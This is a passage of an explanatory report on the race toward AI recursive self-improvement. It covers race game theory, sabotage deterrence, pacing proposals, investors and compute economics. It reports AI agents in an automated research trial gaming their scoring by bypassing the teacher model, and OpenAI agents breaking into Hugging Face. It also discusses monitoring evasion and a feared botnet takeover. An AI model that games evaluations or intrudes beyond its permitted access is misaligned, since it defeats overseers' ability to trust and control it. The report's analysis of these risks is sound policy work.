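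Bessent's fear implies that starting might protect a player from the consequences of the other's lead, which Conitzer's game leaves out. If letting a rival race ahead alone would leave a country worse off by some further amount, d, then in the first game the country does better to answer the rival's start at any r below 1 + d. A government that fears defeat enough will join a race even if it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had raced.

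There is no public evidence that the United States, China or any other government has ordered or paid for RSI with weak supervision. The US government's known interventions in 2026 mostly delayed or restricted models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar abilities. But these measures governed who could use finished models, and a company could have kept automating its research while they were in force.

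Rulers also have a selfish reason to keep control of AI, because they want it for power over others and a system that nobody can stop would not give them that power. An authoritarian government that spends heavily on preventing challenges to its rule seems especially unlikely to build such a system on purpose. The more plausible danger is that officials who fear falling behind accept assurances of control that they cannot check, or fail to restrain the companies. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A ruler who expected to lose a war might also tolerate such risks, having much less to protect.

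In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This small step toward cooperation suggests both governments see some accidents as a shared problem, but a hotline does not slow either country's AI development.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also restrain each other with threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether or not it succeeds. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly" on power that leaves its rivals at its mercy. The rivals therefore have good reason to wreck the project first, by methods ranging from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres.

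Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is fairly easy. They suggest that states keep it stable by making clear in advance which acts would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting others see some of what happens inside them.

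In Conitzer's terms, the threat reduces the benefit of starting. At r = 3/4 in the first game, an expected loss of just over 1/4 makes holding off the better choice. In the second game, once a rival has started, the threat has to be far bigger because it must cancel the whole benefit. This kind of deterrence works best before anyone believes the race has begun.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. Automated research is harder to detect than a missile launch because it can take place in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. It is also unclear what counts as crossing the line. Anthropic says it has crossed its own threshold for faster research while people still choose most of its research directions, and a rival government could see that as a bid for dominance or as business as usual. Sabotage may only cause a delay, since a model's parameters can be copied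 and stored elsewhere. The threat of sabotage could also lead a state to hide its project or rush through the stage at which it was vulnerable. A strike on a data centre might start the war that the policy is meant to prevent.

Covert sabotage leaves little public trace, so it is hard to say whether MAIM is already in effect. Under MAIM's logic, though, even a government that did not care about the risk of uncontrolled RSI to its own people would have to consider how its rivals would respond.

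### Attempts to agree on a pace

Proposals to slow down together predate the present race. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments. *Coordinated Pausing* explored how developers could pause together if one of them found dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a lab should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed the call, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

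In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a mechanism that would allow a globally coordinated pause. On 28 July employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. It warned that automated research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

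Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count showing that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed the statement, including Amodei and Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, while xAI was conspicuously absent.

The signatories wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone, so people had to coordinate to survive.

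Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought the statement was far too soft. He objected to its opening line, that AI could create a much better future but that this was not guaranteed. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed like that. But so many people signed the statement because it was mild, and Mowshowitz thought the extra signatures justified the softer wording.

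### Amodei's plan and its reception

In September, the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compared it to studying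 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The first step matters most for Conitzer's second game, because evaluators inside each company could give its rivals a reason to believe it was holding back.

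The other chief executives responded warmly. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised the same access for evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while xAI had raised $20 billion to build more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race produces bad outcomes but argued that the industry should not police itself. He also noted that Amodei was currently leading the race he proposed to slow. Anthropic would lose less than a challenger if everyone slowed down, but that does not make the plan a bad one.

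Governments were much less receptive. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and protect an American monopoly. Each reaction would confirm the other side's suspicion that it could not count on its rival to show restraint.

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process, but it doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed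 his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Competition law also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together, because an agreement to hold back products can look like a cartel. Amodei asked for government waivers that would let American companies jointly set safety standards. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives cautious lawyers a reason to discourage discussions that could end the race.

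### A limit that everyone can measure

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed a limit that the companies might agree on. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's logarithmic version of the scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki expected AI to help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

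Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this a broader principle on 30 November. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, arguing that people could be unable to control a system they don't understand, even if its goals match theirs. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and they asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

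In Conitzer's game, each player either presses a button or doesn't, but real companies slide into RSI by degrees. He notes that people could make the decision clear-cut by drawing a red line, and a common measure would help them do that. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without those answers, their proposal could work only if the players want to keep their promises, as they would in the second game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

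Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that perplexity is the wrong thing to limit by itself. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, summarises his argument. Perplexity reflects pre-training, but a company can make a model much more capable with reinforcement learning afterwards, and its perplexity will hardly move. He compared OpenAI's published figures with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

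| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure, and that a cap on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach agents to chase scores in unintended ways. He would instead combine several checks, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought the measure highly useful but raised similar problems. He added that differences in data and in how models divide up text make scores hard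 to compare between companies.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full RSI, under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. The gap is a rough measure of how much rivalry shortens the wait, since the company is willing to accept a far longer one if its competitors have to accept it too.

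## What money makes possible, and what funders ask in return

Who could attempt RSI depends largely on what they can afford. Automated AI research costs tens of dollars a night at its cheapest, while Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. Funders could, in principle, insist on some control over how a company uses their money.

### From one chip to a frontier lab

The smallest budget pays for one chip rented overnight. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 126 experiments in a single night, according to VentureBeat. Engineers at the software company Red Hat then ran the program unattended in a data centre. The agent ran 198 experiments and kept 29, improving how well a small model predicts text by 2.3% (Red Hat, 2026). At the program's usual five minutes per experiment, that is about 16 and a half hours of chip time, and such chips typically rent for a few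 dollars an hour. Karpathy wanted agents that make progress "indefinitely and without any of your own involvement", a goal as ambitious as any the big labs have announced, but on this budget the agent made a small model only slightly better.

For about $18,000, Anthropic ran a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that outperformed two of its researchers, 97% to 23%, at training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent had its own closed workspace, and the team had a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored their ideas. The agents worked for five days, at about $22 per agent per hour.

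The comparison favors the agents. They started with working code for the methods that the researchers had tuned, and they could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. The $18,000 covers computing but not the wages of the people who built the test. Anthropic also chose the problem because it has a single objective score, which most safety research lacks.

The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks and models. Their best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but the second best made performance on coding worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, and the gain was too small to tell from noise. They suspect they adapted it poorly. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so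 it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

In August Anthropic reported a better result at full scale. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix failures such as deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one. But this work made Opus 4.8 better behaved and was not meant to make it more capable. It also required access to an unfinished frontier model, which Anthropic does not sell.

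With a few hundred million dollars, a startup can train its own models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) describes how one Mirendil researcher trained a coding model from scratch by choosing which ideas to pursue and which results to trust while agents ran the experiments. Discovery Loop, founded in August by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues, has run more than 5,000 automated improvement cycles with 43 staff. Dean says each employee is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that the company published no data supporting this.

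A frontier lab spends far more. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, or about $33 million a day. At that rate, $650 million would last 20 days and $1.2 billion about five weeks. In the November update to the prospectus for its public share sale, Anthropic disclosed commitments to spend $895.4 billion on data centres through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Much of that capacity will serve customers.

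Self-improvement of a frontier model probably becomes conceivable at about $1 billion. A startup with that much could train one large model, or have agents improve a strong open-weight model. Doing this repeatedly, as recursion requires, looks more like several billion dollars a year. These thresholds are rough. Anthropic's bill includes failed experiments and several projects at once, so a narrower attempt could cost much less, and the startups are betting that they will find cheaper methods. They might also be unable to get enough chips.

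### The funding rounds of 2026

Investors have put large sums into companies with very little to show. Recursive had fewer than 30 employees and no product when investors valued the company at $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). In London, Ineffable Intelligence raised what was then Europe's largest seed round, meaning a company's first big sale of shares, as Muvija M reported for Reuters. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* covers the most recent large round.

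Chinese startups have raised much less, and most are led by young academics rather than people who left big labs. *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), written by the startup news outlet Xiaofanzhuo and published on Huxiu, lists several. The table gives their romanised names and approximate dollar conversions from yuan.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Sum | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
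| Ineffable Intelligence | 27 April | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed |
| Recursive | 13 May | $650 million | $4.65 billion | GV, Greycroft |
| Mirendil, seed | 24 June | $200 million | $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins |
| Rixingji | July | $150 million | Not given | Baidu, which bought a stake |
| Yuanhuan | August | Not given | Not given | Shunwei Capital and the Shanghai Future Industries Fund took part |
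| Chaoyan, two rounds | By September | Nearly $60 million | Not given | IDG Capital and others, then three funds including Zhongguancun Science City |
| Mirendil, second round | 12 November | $1 billion | $5 billion, reported | Kleiner Perkins, Clearlake Capital |
| Discovery Loop | 2 December | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures |

Xiaofanzhuo counted more than $5 billion invested in RSI startups between January and mid-October, over $3 billion of it in the last six months, but called the count incomplete. Mirendil's second round came later, and Xiaofanzhuo put Discovery Loop at $1 billion, so an updated total would exceed $6 billion. The total also depends on which companies count as RSI startups. Ineffable, for example, mainly wants AI to learn from experience. The total excludes the big labs' spending on the same goal. Anthropic alone probably spent more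 on training and research in the first half of the year than all these startups had raised by October.

According to Xiaofanzhuo, no company had yet made the full loop work. Investors were buying early to own a share if one did, on the theory that the product is research that improves itself. Mirendil's valuation rose fivefold in under five months, and Discovery Loop was reportedly already seeking money at a $50 billion valuation.

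### What each kind of funder wants

None of these funders appears to have publicly made its funding conditional on people keeping control of a self-improving system. Most investment contracts are private, so some may contain such terms. The publicly known terms cover money and equipment.

| Funder | Main interest | Possible leverage | Public terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture firms | Shares that multiply in value | Board seats, refusing the next round | None on control |
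| Chip makers | Buyers for their chips | Withholding supply or credit | Revenue targets, equipment in use |
| Cloud providers | Customers, and a share in a rival's success | Restricting computing power | Minimum payments |
| State funds | A strong domestic industry | Grant conditions, backed by law | None on control |
| Donors | A good outcome for the public | Terms set at the start | None on control |
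| Cryptocurrency holders | A quick rise in price | Very little | None |

Venture firms, which buy shares in young companies, have the best chance to ask questions because a startup spending this fast soon needs more money. They seem to find autonomy attractive. GV, Alphabet's venture arm, praised Recursive for building a system that would "write its own benchmarks, and actively rewrite its own codebase". Such a system is no longer bounded in Chen and colleagues' sense. Radical Ventures said one reason it invested in Discovery Loop was that AI would run thousands of experiments "all without human intervention". GV also praised the commitment of Recursive's founders to safety, but described no way of checking it.

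Nvidia invested in Recursive, Ineffable and Mirendil, and reportedly put at least $250 million into Ineffable alone, according to Quartz (2026). These companies may spend much of that money on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia gains when they use more computing power, regardless of who supervises it. Chip makers also lend money to AI companies. Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom, which supplies some of its chips, to help pay for leasing equipment. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. The loan terms could therefore make a long pause more expensive if it hurt sales.

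Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic. Amazon and Google also own shares in it. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic has promised the three companies at least $252 billion over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. They could in theory stop a dangerous project by cutting off its computers, but they could also use that ability against a competitor.

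Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in Recursive, Ineffable, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as well as Anthropic. An investor with stakes in so many rivals cares less about which one wins, so it has less reason than any founder to want a race. But Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind, which is in the race, and competition law would make it risky for Alphabet to press its rivals to slow down together.

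Governments could ask for the most because they also write the laws. The state-owned British Business Bank put $20 million into Ineffable, and the government's Sovereign AI Fund added more. The stated aim was to strengthen British AI in a global race. In China, the Shanghai Future Industries Fund has backed Rixingji, Yuanhuan and Chaoyan, and the Zhongguancun fund calls RSI a key route to the next generation of AI. Neither country's funds are known to have asked for weaker supervision, but they are investing to keep up with rivals.

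Donors and cryptocurrency holders matter less today, though both were early funders. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds research on AI risk, was among Anthropic's first investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic in 2021. FTX collapsed, and its estate sold the stake to institutions in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The new owners had no duty to care what FTX had hoped Anthropic would do. Money from a cryptocurrency token comes with even fewer conditions, since buyers don't get a board seat. Speculators who bought the token linked to Sigil Wen's agents could sell it but had no say in how he ran the agents.

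### Restraint or reward

Investors can lose everything they put in, so they have a reason to dislike recklessness. They can also demand information, and securities law forces a company that sells shares to the public to disclose its risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic said in its prospectus that self-improvement could cause later models to inherit flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate them. Someone who openly hoped to lose control of an AI would also struggle to raise $1 billion from investors.

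The warnings did not deter investors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold a record $81.3 billion of shares to the public in November and another $26 billion privately. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Because Anthropic disclosed this risk, neither the company nor its shareholders could easily claim they did not know about it.

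Financial incentives also work badly for the largest risks. Lawsuits and lost customers hurt the company responsible, so its investors have a reason to prevent ordinary harm, but extinction would wipe out every portfolio equally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The same is true of shares in a careful company and a reckless one, so investors have almost no reason to pay extra for the careful one.

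Markets reward recursive self-improvement. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and claims it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reasons to pressure the company.

Anthropic would still have to pay for its computers if it paused research, but it says customers want more computing than it can supply. For a few months it could probably sell much of the capacity its researchers had stopped using, so the bills are a weaker reason to continue than they seem. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion from computing that cost $2.4 billion to run. The pressure to resume research would come later, when a rival released a better model and customers began to leave.

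Anthropic's shareholders have unusually little power. The founders collectively hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that this gives the public no real say in how the company is run. The arrangement protects the founders whether or not they choose to slow down. A separate trust meant to guard the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors, but all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve it. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion.

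At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he announced the delay to its next big training run, which is some evidence that he meant it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the founders and the trust had been able to hold back Mythos earlier in the year because they felt they were ahead. Amodei's promise would be tested much harder by a delay that let a competitor overtake Anthropic.

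Funders could reward restraint by adapting terms they already use. Amazon's investment in Anthropic could total $33 billion, and Amazon releases part of it only when Anthropic reaches agreed milestones. One milestone could be passing an outside test of whether staff can still halt the company's agents.

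## How much hardware self-improvement needs, and who can get it

Most of a frontier lab's research money goes on chips, because researchers find out what works by running experiments. Someone with few chips might try to compensate by using thousands of AI agents to design better experiments and waste fewer of them. If that worked well enough, a strong model and a modest data centre could sustain RSI. Otherwise, RSI would need a growing supply of hardware, which few organisations have.

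### What a fixed stock of chips allows

Both sides of this dispute use a standard economic formula for how two inputs combine:

Y = (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p)

Y is the speed of progress in AI software, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour from people or AI agents. Each equals 1 at today's level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters compared with labour. The disputed number is the exponent p, which sets how easily one input can replace the other.

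If p is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If p is below zero, a shortage of either input limits output. For example, if compute (K) stays at 1 while labour (L) grows without limit, L^p shrinks towards zero and Y can never exceed a^(1/p). At p = 0 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which has no ceiling. The table shows how many times faster progress would become with compute fixed and a = 0.5.

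| p | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that better software alone could not keep an intelligence explosion going. They borrowed a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to p of about −0.4, and concluded that any such explosion would end before AI software became ten times more efficient. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself.

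The ceiling also depends heavily on a, which gets much less attention. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, a should be roughly compute's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. That would put a at about two-thirds and lower the ceiling at p = −0.2 from 32 to about 8.

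### Trying to measure it

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labour and compute substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more compute per employee the labs bought in response, the better substitutes compute and labour would be. The labs shifted strongly towards compute, which implies that p is about 0.6 and that there would be no ceiling.

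Whitfill and Wu then counted compute in "near-frontier" experiments, meaning trial runs about as large as a lab's real training runs. Models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. This version gave the opposite result, with p so far below zero that extra researchers would not speed up progress at all unless they could also run more experiments.

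The data cannot show which version is right. There were only 27 yearly observations, and since labs do not publish how much compute they use for research, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and training compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in a model about those experiments.

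Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know p by estimating how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, this gain must be at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much coding agents help them, they estimated it at roughly 9%, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it was getting stronger. Self-reports are weak evidence, and the paper lists figures that labs could publish instead, including how much compute they spend on running AI researchers, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no data.

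Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could start and then stall. AI might make one part of training far more efficient, probably a part whose results are easy to check, while another part hardly improves. If a training run needs both, the part that hardly improved would eventually account for nearly all the cost, and further gains on the other part would barely help.

Estimates based on past progress may also be too optimistic about progress on fixed hardware. Labs found their improvements while their compute was growing fast, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, and some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives only small gains unless it is trained with a lot of compute. Someone with a few hundred chips could therefore test many ideas and miss the ones that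 matter most.

### The case that chips will not be the limit

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, thinks p for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates for other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that manufacturing is a poor guide. In most factory studies, the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion might change it by a factor of thousands. Studies over longer periods find values closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Factories take years to do this, but fast-thinking AI researchers might take days or weeks.

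Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The median guess was six times. He also thinks manufacturing figures imply implausibly low ceilings on the speed of software progress. With p = −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make it more than about six times faster. Davidson thinks they could make it at least ten times faster by designing better experiments, stopping failing ones early and making every part of the system more efficient.

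Davidson's best argument is that research needs experiments, and chips matter only for running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't let labs run more of those, because labs use the gains to train stronger models. Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet progress has not slowed. Labs have also hired many more researchers, who may have compensated for the scarcer experiments, but that would support his view that labour can replace experiments.

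He concedes that chips could become the limit after software has improved a great deal, but thinks that values of p between −0.2 and 0 hardly matter in the early stages. In the table, however, progress with a thousand times more labour is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0. He defined a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) within a year and without new hardware, and very tentatively put the chance of one at 10–40%.

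METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. At p = −1, even unlimited labour could only double the pace, so this is evidence against the lowest estimates of p, though weak because Anthropic's compute was growing too.

### Getting more from each experiment

The dispute depends partly on whether AI can choose experiments well, because a researcher who wastes fewer of them needs less compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* by giving the choice of experiments and the coding to different agents. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out every experiment. Human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and no AI help in choosing experiments.

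Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on eight research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. They also recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores 2.3 times as efficiently, though the confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

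The trend may matter more than the result. For the best models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, the forecast chance that better choice of experiments alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They called this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the trend on one chip also holds for the thousands of chips a frontier lab uses at once.

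The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating, so models are reaching an expert's score much sooner but are not going beyond it at a faster rate. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in 540 final entries from the models. Most entries combined known methods or tuned an existing one. The experts did not invent anything either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

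The tests were also tidier than real research because each task had a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four tasks, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by about half, though with so few tasks a drop that size could be chance. Unlike the best human researchers, the models rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was luck.

### Who has the chips

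According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that Google alone had about a quarter of the world's supply.

Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for the companies that train the strongest models, covering both research and serving customers in December 2025.

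| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million probably running at the time. Most of the rest went to smaller AI developers, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing what people see on social media. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years, leaving much less for anyone else to rent.

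The year-old figures are already too low. New capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

AI compute is even more concentrated by country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker, will probably produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. Any government other than America's or China's would have to import most of the hardware to run a frontier-scale project on its own soil.

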